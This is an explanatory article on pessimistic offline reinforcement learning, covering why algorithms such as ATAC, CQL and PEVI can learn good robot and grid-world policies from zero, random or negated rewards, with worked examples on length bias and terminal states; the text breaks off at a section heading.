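# Why pessimistic offline reinforcement learning can succeed with wrong or random rewards

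## Offline reinforcement learning, pessimism and wrong rewards

Offline reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning that trains a decision-making policy on a fixed set of recorded experience, with no new interaction. In online reinforcement learning, the learner improves by trial and error, adjusting its actions based on the rewards it collects. Trial and error in medicine or driving is too expensive or puts people at risk, but recordings such as health records and logs of human drivers often already exist. Offline methods try to learn a policy that is better than the one that produced the recordings.

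Each recorded step carries a reward, a number that scores it. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced every reward with zero, a random number or its own negative, and found that several well-known algorithms still learned good policies on many standard datasets. This is surprising because one would expect a learned policy to be only as good as its rewards. They attribute the result to the algorithms' deliberate caution, which the field calls pessimism, combined with a bias in how people usually collect data that happens to help.

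### The basic terms

Reinforcement learning is usually modeled as a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in a state $s$ (for a walking robot, roughly its posture and speed). The learner picks an action $a$ (the torques at the joints) and receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s'|s,a)$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state. It lasts until a time limit unless a terminal transition, such as a fall, ends it early.

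The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later ones shrunk by a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1: $r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots$ At $\gamma=0.99$, the setting that Li and colleagues used for simulated robots, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 100. The value of a state is the return that a policy can expect from there on. The value of a state and action together, written $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the expected return after taking $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. The Bellman equation ties each value to the next:

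$$Q^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P,\;a'\sim\pi}\left[Q^\pi(s',a')\right].$$

Most reinforcement learning algorithms fit a function $Q$ that approximately satisfies this equation and then shift the policy towards actions with high $Q$.

An offline dataset is a set of tuples $(s,a,r,s')$. The behaviour policy is the policy, or mixture of policies, that collected them, and the data support is the set of state-action pairs that the data distribution can produce. The simplest way to use such a dataset is behaviour cloning, which treats the recorded actions as correct answers and trains a model to reproduce them. Behaviour cloning doesn't use the rewards, so changing them doesn't affect its score. This makes it the natural comparison for an algorithm trained on wrong rewards, because if that algorithm only matched behaviour cloning, imitation would be enough to explain its performance.

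### Why untested actions look too good

The problem with learning $Q$ from a fixed dataset arises even with a single state and a single step. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) uses this case, the multi-armed bandit, to isolate the problem. Each action has a true average reward, which the learner estimates from noisy samples in the dataset. If the noise has variance 1, the estimate for an action that appears $N$ times has variance $1/N$.

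Suppose one good action has a true average of 0.5 and appears 100 times, and ten poor actions have a true average of 0 and appear once each. The estimate for the good action is accurate to about 0.1, while the other ten are off by about 1 in either direction. If the learner picks the action with the highest estimate, it picks a poor one about 97 times in 100. The error comes from taking the maximum, even though each estimate is unbiased. The maximum favours actions whose estimates noise has pushed up, and the rarest actions have the noisiest estimates. Jin and colleagues call this spurious correlation, because the choice of policy and the errors in the estimates come from the same data.

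This gets worse in longer problems. The right-hand side of the Bellman equation contains $Q$ at the *next* state, for whatever action the policy would take there. If that action never appears in the data, a neural network still returns a value for it, and if the value is too high, the error spreads to the estimates for earlier states. An online learner can correct this by trying the overrated action, getting a poor reward and lowering the estimate, but an offline learner can't try the action.

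A pessimistic algorithm instead gives low estimated values to actions whose consequences the data do not show, so an action gets a high estimate only if the data support it. In the bandit above, subtracting $2/\sqrt{N}$ from each estimate lowers the good action's estimate by 0.2 and each of the others by 2, and the learner now picks wrongly about 10 times in 100. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes subtracting a penalty in uncertain regions as the reverse of the online approach, which adds a bonus there to encourage exploration.

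### How the algorithms build it in

Pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), the algorithm of Jin and colleagues, does the subtraction openly. It works backwards from the last step $h=H$ of an episode of fixed length and computes

$$Q_h(s,a)=\big[\text{estimated reward}\big]+\big[\text{estimated value of the next state}\big]-\Gamma_h(s,a).$$

Both estimates come from the data, and the penalty $\Gamma_h$ is larger where they are less certain. In small problems the penalty can be calculated from counts. Li and colleagues use one proportional to $1/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$, where $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the pair $(s,a)$ appears in the data.

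Jin and colleagues prove that, with a suitable penalty, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most twice the total penalty along the best policy's path, so poor data on bad actions does not loosen the bound. The proof's only assumption about the data is that the recorded rewards and next states come from the real task. Wrong rewards violate that assumption, and the guarantee then covers only PEVI's performance on the wrong reward.

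Conservative Q-learning (CQL) puts the caution into the training loss of a neural network. To the usual squared error in the Bellman equation it adds

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{data}}\Big[\log\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s,a')-Q(s,a)\Big],$$

which pushes down the actions with the highest estimates and pushes the recorded action back up. A larger $\alpha$ means more pessimism.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids the problem by evaluating only actions in the dataset. It estimates the value of the better recorded actions in each state, then imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that exceed that estimate. Li and colleagues classify it as an algorithm without explicit pessimism, though in their experiments it sometimes behaved as if it were pessimistic.

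The algorithm behind the most striking results is ATAC, short for Adversarially Trained Actor Critic. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set it up as a game between a policy $\pi$ (the actor) and a value function $f$ (the critic). The critic minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[f(s,\pi)-f(s,a)\big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(f-\mathcal{T}^\pi f)(s,a)^2\big],$$

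and the policy then maximises the first term under that critic. Here $f(s,\pi)$ is the critic's average value for the actions the policy would take, $f(s,a)$ is its value for the recorded action, and $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$ is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. So the first term measures how much better the policy looks than the behaviour policy, and the critic makes that margin as small as the second term permits. The weight $\beta$ sets how closely the critic must respect the recorded rewards and transitions. A smaller $\beta$ leaves it freer to rate the policy badly, which means more pessimism.

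In the limiting case $\beta=0$, ATAC's objective does not include the rewards, and Cheng and colleagues observe that the algorithm then resembles behaviour cloning. Wrong rewards would therefore not affect a run at $\beta=0$, which should score about as well as imitation does.

PSPI (pessimistic soft policy iteration), from *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), is closely related to ATAC. Its critic minimises the policy's own estimated value without comparing it with the value of a recorded action, and again a smaller $\beta$ means more pessimism. Cheng and colleagues call this absolute pessimism and ATAC's approach relative pessimism. ATAC's policy can always copy the behaviour policy, which makes the margin exactly zero, so in theory it should do no worse than the behaviour policy at any $\beta$. PSPI has that assurance only when $\beta$ is well chosen.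 *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) notes that PSPI's critic step is hard to implement as written, and that the neural-network version still relies on conventional value updates.

The decision transformer has no explicit pessimism, so Li and colleagues could not tune its pessimism as they did for the other algorithms. It is a sequence model, like a language model, and it predicts the next action from recent states and actions and from a target return that the user supplies. Li and colleagues drew the target at random from the top 10% of recorded returns, as measured by whichever reward was in the data.

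### The robots and the datasets

Most of the evidence comes from D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets, and in particular from three simulated robots that should move forward as fast as possible. The hopper has one leg and walker2d has two. The third, halfcheetah, is a running robot whose episodes always last 1,000 steps. The hopper and walker2d can fall, and a fall ends the episode. The hopper's true reward at each step is

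$$r=1+\frac{\Delta x}{\Delta t}-0.001\,\|\tau\|^2,$$

that is, one point for still being up, plus forward speed, minus a small charge for the torque $\tau$ that it applies. Halfcheetah's reward has no point for staying up, since its episodes never end early.

D4RL reports results as a normalised score, where 0 is the return of a random policy and 100 is the return of an expert reference policy. Scores slightly above 100 are possible. Each robot comes with five datasets, which differ in the policies that generated the data. The last column gives the average score that Li and colleagues computed for the recorded hopper behaviour.

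| Dataset | Source of the recordings | Hopper score |
|---|---|---|
| random | an untrained policy | 1.2 |
| medium | a partly trained policy | 44.3 |
| medium-replay | everything gathered while training up to the medium level | 15.0 |
| medium-expert | medium and expert data together | 64.8 |
| expert | a fully trained policy | 108.5 |

### Three wrong rewards and one result

Li and colleagues kept the states and actions but replaced the rewards in three ways. The zero reward is 0 at every step, so all policies score equally. The random reward is a separate draw for each step from the uniform distribution on 0 to 1, regardless of what the robot did. The negated reward is the true reward with its sign flipped, so it penalises behaviour that should be rewarded.

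They write that none of the three rewards encourages the robot to stay up. This seems doubtful for the random reward, which averages half a point per step. If falling ends the episode, a robot that falls stops earning points, so the random reward acts as a weak bonus for staying alive. Success with the negated reward is harder to explain.

On hopper-medium, behaviour cloning scores 53.3, while ATAC, trained on the same data with negated rewards, scores 91.5. Copying the data cannot account for this gap of 38 points. ATAC's score with negated rewards is also higher than the 84.8 it reached with the true rewards. These scores are averages over ten training runs with 50 test episodes each. On their web page *Survival Instinct in Offline RL*, which has videos of the robots, Li, Misra and colleagues add that the learned policies look different from the behaviour policy, while policies trained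 on different rewards look much like one another.

The 91.5 result used $\beta = 1$, so the negated rewards did enter the critic's objective and ATAC wasn't simply ignoring them. The value chosen with the true rewards was $\beta = 10$, so the run with negated rewards used the more pessimistic setting.

Two details of the set-up make the result less surprising. Li and colleagues chose $\beta$ from four candidates, separately for each dataset and reward label, by running trial policies in the simulator and keeping the value with the best true score, so the tuning used a little information about the real task. Before training on wrong rewards, they also deleted the terminal transitions, the steps in which the robot falls, from the hopper and walker2d data. If those had stayed in, a policy could have fallen over and still kept within the data. The deletion alone does not explain the high score,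 though, because ATAC scored 88.1 with true rewards and the same deletion, close to its usual result.

### Why online learning should fail here

Under the negated hopper reward, standing still loses one point per step, which at $\gamma=0.99$ adds up to a loss of about 100 if it continues forever. Hopping forward loses more. Falling over loses about one point per step on the way down, and then the losses stop. Only hopping backwards at more than one unit of distance per second does better, because the penalty on forward speed then becomes a reward larger than the penalty for being up. An online learner is free to experiment, so it will sooner or later try falling over or hopping backwards, and its true score will be very low either way.

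The offline learner cannot make either discovery by experiment. Because the terminal transitions are gone, the data don't show that a fall ends the losses, and pessimism assigns a low value to what the data leave out. In the code that Li and colleagues used for ATAC and PSPI, the lower limit on estimated values is twice as negative as the worst return possible under the negated reward. An action outside the data can therefore be rated worse than a lifetime of penalties for hopping forward, so the policy that maximises these estimates keeps hopping. Li and colleagues named this long-term tendency to stay within the data support the survival instinct.

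## Early experiments that removed or replaced the rewards

Researchers noticed before 2023 that some offline algorithms barely need the rewards. Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021), in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, found this while preparing to test a method that shows people pairs of recorded clips, asks which is better, learns a reward function from the answers and trains a policy on it. Such a method can't be judged on a dataset where any reward would do, so they first checked which D4RL datasets need a correct reward. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) published the journal version, *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, with results for four algorithms.

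### Training with zero or average rewards

Shin and colleagues tested four algorithms on 17 datasets. They trained each algorithm with the true rewards, then with every reward set to zero, and then with every reward set to the dataset's average. The algorithms were CQL, advantage-weighted regression (AWR), BCQ, and BEAR. The last two learn a $Q$ function but restrict the policy to actions that resemble the recorded ones.

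The table gives some of the results for AWR, averaged over three training runs. The scores are raw returns, not normalised ones.

| Dataset | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward | Random policy | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 1152.1 | 1192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 | 0.0% |
| hopper-random | 123.3 | 129.8 | 29.1 | 18.3 | 0.0% |
| halfcheetah-medium | 4096.0 | 3984.4 | 3898.3 | −285.8 | 2.5% |
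| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 4138.2 | 3934.7 | 3830.2 | −285.8 | 4.6% |
| flow-merge-random | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 | 57.7% |
| maze2d-medium | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 | 86.3% |
| maze2d-umaze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 | 87.3% |

The last column is

$$\text{degradation}=\frac{\max(\text{true}-\text{best},\,0)}{\text{true}-\text{worst}}\times 100\%,$$

where "best" and "worst" are the highest and lowest of the three returns that use no reward information (average, zero and random policy). A degradation of 0% therefore means that at least one of the three matched the true reward. It can hide a large loss under another: on hopper-random, AWR fell from 123.3 to 29.1 with zero rewards, but the average reward made up for it.

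Performance collapsed without the true rewards in Maze2D, where a ball must roll to a fixed target in a maze. The dataset is one long recording of a ball travelling between randomly chosen points, so only the reward distinguishes the target from any other place in the maze. On maze2d-medium, AWR without the true rewards did worse than a random policy, and BCQ and CQL lost most of their return. BEAR did badly even with the true rewards, so its return could not fall much further. AWR's return also collapsed on flow-merge, a traffic simulation with data from a random policy.

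Shin and colleagues attribute the pattern to the quality and variety of the data. Offline algorithms stay close to the recorded actions, so with expert data they should act like an expert whatever the reward. Later work proves this under certain assumptions. When the data are random or come from many tasks, the learner needs the reward to choose among the recorded behaviours.

The scores only partly support this, because degradation can also be low when an algorithm makes poor use of the true rewards. On halfcheetah-expert, AWR scored 468 with true rewards and 493 with zeros, while BEAR scored above 10,000 with either, so only BEAR kept expert-like behaviour without the rewards. AWR also looks robust on halfcheetah-medium-replay, but CQL scored higher there with the true rewards and lost far more without them, falling from 5,603 to 1,145 with the average reward and to −512 with zeros. The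 effect of removing the rewards therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the data.

### Why AWR with zero rewards is behaviour cloning

For AWR the link to imitation is exact. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019) describes a method that imitates recorded actions but gives more weight to those that turned out well. Let $R(s,a)$ be the return that followed a recorded step, and let $V(s)$ be an estimate of the average return from that state, fitted to the same data. The difference is the advantage, $A(s,a)=R(s,a)-V(s)$. The policy then maximises

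$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{data}}\Big[\log\pi(a|s)\,\exp\big(A(s,a)/\lambda\big)\Big],$$

where the temperature $\lambda$ sets how strongly the weights favour good outcomes.

If every reward is zero, every recorded return is zero, and the best fit for $V$ is zero in every state. Every advantage is then zero, and every weight is $\exp(0)=1$. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{data}}\big[\log\pi(a|s)\big],$$

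which is the objective of behaviour cloning. The zero-reward column for AWR is therefore a behaviour-cloning score, apart from any error in fitting $V$. On halfcheetah-medium, the true rewards raised AWR's return by only about 5% over that level.

### Why a constant reward can carry information

A constant reward looks just as empty as zero, but like the random reward it pays for staying up if episodes can end early. With a reward of $c$ at every step and $n$ steps left, the return is

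$$R=c\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}.$$

When $c$ is positive, this grows with $n$. Suppose half of the recorded runs through some state fall after 50 more steps and the other half continue for 1,000. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $c=1$, their returns are about 39.5 and 100. The average is about 70, so the advantages are roughly −30 and +30. With $\lambda=20$, AWR gives the action that led to the long run about 20 times the weight of the action that led to the fall. The policy therefore learns to stay up, even though the reward is the same at every step. With $c=-1$, the action that led to the fall gets the larger weight instead.

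Shin and colleagues give this argument in general form and conclude that terminal states leak information about the task. Their scores are consistent with it. On all five hopper datasets, AWR did better with the average reward than with zeros, and on hopper-random the average reward helped as much as the true one. Halfcheetah showed no consistent difference. Its episodes never end early, so actions don't affect the number of steps left. Each score comes from only three training runs, so some of the smaller hopper gaps may be noise.

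A constant positive reward therefore helps when the longer recorded runs are also the better ones, a property known as length bias. This is the case for a robot that must not fall. In a maze where reaching the goal ends the episode, the same constant would reward the agent for wandering instead of reaching the goal.

### Labelling unlabelled data with zero

*How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) studied a case closer to practice, in which only a small part of the data has true rewards. The usual approach is to train a model on the labelled part to predict the missing rewards. Yu and colleagues instead shifted the reward scale so that the lowest reward in the task was zero, then gave every unlabelled step a reward of zero. They call this unlabelled data sharing (UDS) and ran it with CQL.

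The AntMaze experiments, in which a four-legged robot must reach a goal in a maze, combined 10,000 labelled expert steps with a large unlabelled dataset. In the medium maze, UDS scored 82.7, compared with 17.2 for training on the labelled steps alone, 0.0 for the reward-prediction model, and 83.1 for training with the true rewards for all the data. In the large maze, UDS scored 33.1, compared with 0.7 for the labelled steps alone and 50.2 with all the true rewards.

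They explain the result with a lower bound on the learned policy's true return:

$$J(\pi)\;\geq\;J(\pi_\beta)-\text{reward bias}-\text{sampling error}+\text{policy improvement}.$$

Here $J$ is the expected true return and $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy of the combined dataset. More data reduces the sampling error, while the false zeros can add reward bias, which equals

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\big(d^{\pi_\beta}(s,a)-d^{\pi}(s,a)\big)\big(1-f(s,a)\big)\,r(s,a).$$

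In this sum, $d$ is the share of time a policy spends at a state-action pair, and $f$ is the fraction of that pair's records that have true labels. The bias grows when the learned policy no longer includes rewarding behaviour whose records are unlabelled.

Several common situations limit the harm from the bias. If someone labels a random tenth of the data, the zeros shrink the average reward of every state-action pair to about a tenth of its true value, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. If the unlabelled data come from a poor policy, their true rewards were low, so zero is nearly right. In tasks with a long horizon, the sampling error in the bound grows with the square of $1/(1-\gamma)$ while the bias grows only in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the benefit of extra data can outweigh the harm from some false labels.

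Yu and colleagues also explain why zero rewards can work better than a reward model. The model overestimates some rewards and underestimates others, and a learner that maximises its return favours the steps with overestimated rewards. Zero is the lowest possible reward, so it never overestimates, and using it applies pessimism to the reward itself. In *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) refine this idea by estimating a lower bound on the reward function from the scarce labels, which they say is simpler than bounding $Q$ or the transitions.

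UDS can also fail badly. With 10,000 labelled steps from hopper-medium and a million unlabelled steps from hopper-random, it scored 9.9, compared with 28.7 for training on the labelled steps alone. Yu and colleagues attribute this to reward bias. Keeping only the unlabelled steps with high conservative $Q$-values raised the score to 33.2.

Imitation is enough to explain some of the large gains. UDS raised the score from 9.6 to 95.9 when the labelled steps were random and the unlabelled ones came from an expert, but a learner that copied the unlabelled data would also have done well.

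### Choosing which rewards to label

If much of the data can go unlabelled, someone with a limited budget has to decide which steps to label. In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) studied this choice by giving a learner the true rewards at selected states and filling in the rest as UDS does. Most of their tests ran standard offline Q-learning on small grids and graphs, using data from a policy that acted expertly about half the time and randomly otherwise.

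The choice of which states to label strongly affected the results. In a 16-state graph where the best return is 8.0, labelling a random half of the states gave 6.0. The best simple rule tested, which favours states that lead to states with high value under the current policy, gave 7.7. But no rule was best in every task. In a task with two rooms joined by a narrow door, the agent reached the goal about 70% of the time when a random half of the states were labelled, and about 20% of the time when the states most visited in the data were labelled. The data rarely include passing through the door, so a rule based on visits tends to leave it unlabelled.

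Chaudhari and colleagues also found that the best possible selections included states along high-return paths and, in tasks with random transitions, states from which the learner could recover after a slip. In tasks with traps, the trap states were among the first selected, even when only a few states could be labelled. This makes sense if the default label is zero, which is a cautious guess only where no true reward is lower. An unlabelled trap would then have the same reward as an empty square, so the learner would have no reason to avoid it.

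*Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva, 2026) lets the learner keep the labels to train a reward model, which the experiments above did not allow. The method labels states where the reward model is uncertain and from which the current policy can reach high-value states. The model then estimates the remaining rewards conservatively, and IQL learns the policy. The table shows the share of states that needed a label to reach a given fraction of the return obtained with all rewards.

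| Dataset | Fraction of full return | Their method | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| maze2d-medium | 80% | 0.05% | 1.22% |
| maze2d-medium | 95% | 0.20% | 2.25% |
| halfcheetah | 80% | 0.30% | 0.36% |
| halfcheetah | 95% | 0.71% | 7.06% |

The maze result is more informative because AWR with zero rewards kept only about a quarter of its return on maze2d-medium. The labels must therefore matter there, and 0.20% of the dataset is still only about 4,000 labels. On halfcheetah-medium-replay, AWR with zero rewards kept 93% of its return, so reaching 80% of the full return on similar data may be weak evidence that the labels helped. CQL is a better test there because it collapsed without rewards in the experiments by Shin and colleagues. When Zhang and colleagues used CQL instead of IQL, they needed labels for 0.55% of the halfcheetah states to reach 90%.

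### Scores that imitation does not explain

Closeness to the recorded actions explains why a learner without rewards can do about as well as its data, but not why one should do much better than the data when a mediocre policy collected it. The 2023 tables already contained signs of such improvement. On hopper-medium, CQL scored 2,099 with zero rewards and 1,710 with the true ones, while AWR with zero rewards, which amounts to behaviour cloning, scored 964.

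That comparison is weak evidence on its own. AWR imitated poorly in these experiments, scoring only 428 with zero rewards on hopper-expert, where BEAR scored 2,826. Each score also comes from just three runs. Li and colleagues' hopper-medium result, in which ATAC with negated rewards beat behaviour cloning, is stronger evidence.

The AWR derivation doesn't explain that result either. With negated rewards, AWR would give the largest weights to the recorded actions that turned out worst, so its policy should perform worse than plain imitation. Li and colleagues suggest that the difference arises over many steps. Behaviour cloning copies one action at a time, and its small errors can add up until the robot reaches states that the data do not cover. The survival instinct biases a pessimistic algorithm towards avoiding such states.

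## A small example worked by hand

This made-up example shows how the survival instinct can produce a good policy from a wrong reward. An upright robot has two actions. If it walks, it earns a true reward of 1 and stays upright. If it lunges, it earns 0 and falls over, after which it can earn nothing more. The data contain many examples of both actions, but every recording stops at the fall, so there are no data on what happens next.

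The discount is 0.9, and the learner assigns a value of −20 to any state it has no data from. This number comes from the lower limit on estimated values that Li and colleagues used for ATAC and PSPI,

$$V_{\min}=\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\min(-1,\;\tilde r_{\min}),$$

where $\tilde r_{\min}$ is the lowest reward in the data. With $\gamma=0.9$ and no reward below −1, the formula gives −20. A neural network may not push every unseen state all the way down to this limit, so the example shows pessimism at full strength.

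### Walking wins under every reward

Walking leads back to the same state, so the value $x$ of walking forever satisfies $x=r+0.9x$, which gives $x=10r$. The value of lunging is its reward plus the discounted value of the unknown state, $r+0.9\times(-20)=r-18$.

| Reward in the data | Walk | Lunge |
|---|---|---|
| true | 10 | −18 |
| zero | 0 | −18 |
| random (average 0.5) | 5 | −17.5 |
| negated | −10 | −18 |

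The learner picks walking in every row, and its true return is always 10. The random draws can't change this, because even if every draw for walking were 0 and every draw for lunging were 1, walking would have a value of 0 and lunging a value of −17.

Behaviour cloning does much worse on the same data. Suppose the recorded robot walked 70% of the time and lunged 30% of the time, and the clone reproduces those proportions. Its true return $V$ satisfies $V=0.7(1+0.9V)$, so $V=0.7/0.37$, or about 1.9. The clone has about a 3% chance of staying upright for ten steps.

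The pessimistic learner also does better than its data. The recorded runs average only two or three walking steps before the fall, and none goes on forever. But each walking step ends in a state that the data cover, so the learner can chain these steps into a run longer than any recorded one.

### Why longer runs look better

The example has a length bias because longer runs earn more true reward. Pessimism makes the learner prefer long runs even when the reward penalises every step. The table compares plans that walk for $n$ steps and then lunge. With negated rewards, the estimated value of such a plan is $-10-8\times0.9^n$.

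| Walking steps before the lunge | True return | Estimate with negated rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −18 |
| 2 | 1.9 | −16.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | −12.8 |
| no lunge | 10 | −10 |

The plans rank in the same order in both columns. Each extra step adds a reward of −1 but also delays the −20, and the delay raises the learner's return by more than the step lowers it. The learner so acts as if it were rewarded for surviving, and in these data the runs that survive longest are also the best ones.

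Li and colleagues explain on their web page that real datasets often have this property because people cut bad runs short. They commonly stop and reset a robot that is clearly making no progress, since time for collecting data is limited, and they also step in when a run becomes unsafe.

### When the penalty is too small

The result depends on how low the learner values the unknown. Suppose it assigns $-10R$ to unseen states, as if every step after the fall cost $R$. Lunging under negated rewards is then worth $-9R$, and walking is still worth −10, so walking wins only if

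$$R>\frac{10}{9}\approx1.11.$$

The value of −20 corresponds to $R=2$, which is pessimistic enough, but $R=1$ is not, even though it assigns the unknown the worst possible return under the negated reward. The lunge incurs no loss, so it delays the losses by one step, and the learner chooses lunging at −9 over walking at −10. With zero rewards, much less pessimism is enough, since any $R$ above 0 makes walking the better choice. With random rewards, no pessimism is needed, because walking yields an average reward of 0.5 per step.

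The threshold also rises if the bad path takes longer to leave the data. If lunging took $k$ recorded steps, each with a reward of 0, walking would have the higher value only if $R>1/0.9^k$. For seven steps this is about 2.1, so a value of −20 would no longer be low enough. A discount closer to 1 lowers the threshold. At 0.99, $R=2$ is enough for paths of up to 68 steps.

In some algorithms, the designer directly sets a quantity similar to $R$. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one such algorithm, MOReL. It trains several models of the environment on the data and treats a state-action pair as unknown if their predictions disagree too much. Any simulated run that reaches an unknown pair moves permanently to a state called HALT, where each step gives a large negative reward, $-\kappa$. At a discount of 0.9, staying in HALT forever is worth $-10\kappa$, so $\kappa$ has the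 same role as $R$.

### When the robot can also stand still

We now add a third recorded action, standing, which has a true reward of 0 and leaves the robot upright. With negated rewards and unseen states valued at −20, standing is worth 0, walking −10 and lunging −18. The learner therefore stands still forever, so it survives but has a true return of 0. If the data were 40% walking, 30% standing and 30% lunging, behaviour cloning would earn about 1.1, so the pessimistic learner does worse than imitation.

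Pessimism rules out lunging, but more pessimism doesn't help the learner choose walking over standing, because standing also stays within the data support. The choice between these two safe actions depends on the reward. With true rewards, the learner walks. With zero rewards, walking and standing tie at 0, and a penalty for rarely recorded actions would favour whichever appears more often in the data. With random rewards, both are worth about 5, so the choice depends on which action happened to get the higher draws. An attacker who set the rewards anywhere between −1 and 1 could make the robot stand but not lunge.

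The data have therefore lost their positive bias, even though standing is harmless in itself. Long runs are no longer always good, and a policy that survives can now be useless.

Wrong labels do less damage when they are mixed with correct ones. If a fraction $p$ of the walking labels have the wrong sign, the average reward for walking is $1-2p$, and standing has a higher average reward only when $p$ is above one half. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) reports that its method deteriorated significantly only when all the reward labels were negated, and tentatively attributes this robustness to pessimism. Averaging may explain part of it, at least for smaller shares of wrong labels.

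### When the data show the fall as an ending

This variant has two actions again, but the recordings mark the fall as a terminal transition. No rewards follow a terminal transition, so learning algorithms normally give the state after it a value of 0. Lunging is then worth only its immediate reward.

| Reward in the data | Walk | Lunge, with the fall marked as terminal |
|---|---|---|
| true | 10 | 0 |
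| zero | 0 | 0 |
| random (average 0.5) | 5 | 0.5 |
| negated | −10 | 0 |

With negated rewards, the robot now lunges at once. The −20 no longer applies because the data include what follows the fall. The robot can therefore fall and still stay within the data support, which is why Li and colleagues removed these transitions from their walking-robot data.

This effect of terminal states was known before the work on offline learning. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves a version of it for an idealised agent whose death implicitly has a value of 0. The agent seeks certain death if all rewards are negative and avoids death if they are non-negative. Death stays at 0 when the other rewards shift, so adding a constant to every reward can reverse the agent's behaviour. In the example, subtracting 2 from each true reward makes walking worth −10 and lunging −2. But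 if the unknown keeps its original value of −20, lunging is worth −20 to the robot, and it keeps walking.

Imitation learning algorithms, which often have to infer a reward from expert recordings, have the same problem. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the preference for longer episodes survival bias and the preference for shorter ones termination bias. Survival bias comes from the sign of the rewards, unlike the survival instinct, which comes from pessimism and can oppose the effect of that sign.

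Either bias can make an algorithm look better than it is. *DERAIL* (2020) includes a pair of three-state tests for this. In both, the agent can either move between two states until time runs out or end the episode early. Every reward is +1 in one test and −1 in the other. An algorithm that gives every state a negative reward does well on the second test and badly on the first, so a good score on just one test may reflect only the bias.

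One remedy is to give the terminal state its own reward. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) treats the end of an episode as a state that the agent never leaves and learns a reward for it from expert recordings. If that reward is $\rho$ per step, lunging under negated rewards is worth $9\rho$, and walking is better when $\rho$ is below $-10/9$. This is the same threshold as before, with $\rho=-R$, so an explicit penalty on a known fall has the same effect as a pessimistic value for an unknown fall.

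### The published grid world

Li and colleagues illustrate the survival instinct with a slightly larger problem. An agent on a five-by-five grid has 20 steps to reach a key. It can move forward, turn left or turn right. Its true reward is 1 for first reaching the key, −1 for touching lava, and −0.01 for any other step. Once at the key, the agent stays there and receives a reward of 0.

The dataset has 500 episodes but only two paths. In 100 episodes the agent takes the best path to the key, and in the other 400 it touches the lava, where the recording stops. Li and colleagues trained PEVI on these data with the true reward and with each of the three wrong rewards. All four policies reached the key and scored 0.92, the best possible return. Behaviour cloning scored −1.19 because it followed the more common path into the lava.

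PEVI gives any state without data the value

$$V_{\min,h}=\big[\text{lowest possible return}\big]-\beta\,(H-h+1)-1,$$

where $H$ is 20, $h$ is the current step and $\beta$ sets the strength of pessimism. Even at $\beta=0$, this value is below the worst return that the reward allows. With zero rewards, the path to the key is worth 0 and the path into the lava −1. With random rewards, the path to the key collects about 0.5 at each of 20 steps, and the path into the lava stops collecting early.

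Negated rewards give a much closer result. The path to the key is worth −0.92. Entering the lava now gives a reward of +1, but the unknown state after it is worth −2, so the path into the lava is worth −1 plus 0.01 for each ordinary step. The path to the key therefore has the higher value only if the agent takes fewer than eight ordinary steps to reach the lava. A positive $\beta$ widens the margin in the key's favor, because it lowers the value of an unseen state by $\beta$ for every remaining step but subtracts at most $\beta/10$ per step on the path to the key, which appears 100 times in the data.

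The parts of the two problems correspond closely.

| Robot example | Grid world |
|---|---|
| walking forever | reaching the key and staying there |
| lunging | stepping into the lava |
| no data after the fall | recordings stop at the lava |
| −20 for unseen states | $V_{\min,h}$ for unseen states |
| no standing action | no full-length run that misses the key |

In the grid world, a behaviour clone that always takes the most common action goes into the lava, because 80% of the recorded episodes do. A clone that copied the proportions of actions in the data would reach the key about one time in five. In the robot example, a clone that always took the most common action would walk forever and earn 10, the same as the pessimistic learner. It would fail only if most of the recorded actions were lunges. The pessimistic learner walks in either case, as long as the data contain enough walking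 steps to estimate their value.

Li and colleagues built the length bias into the grid world, so the example shows that the mechanism works but not how often real data have this bias. Their data collection rule also ends any run that has not reached the key after 19 of the 20 steps. None of the 500 episodes needed this cutoff, but it would matter in data where the agent sometimes wandered safely around the grid. Without the cutoff, a wandering run could last as long as a successful one, just as standing still can in other tasks. With it, the wandering run ends one step early in a state without data, which PEVI values below the worst return still possible from there.

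## What has been proved

Li and colleagues prove that the reasoning behind the robot example and the grid world applies much more widely. They show that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm, trained on any bounded reward, finds a policy that approximately maximises that reward among the policies that stay within the data support. They then describe kinds of data for which this is enough to achieve a high true return.

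### The constrained problem

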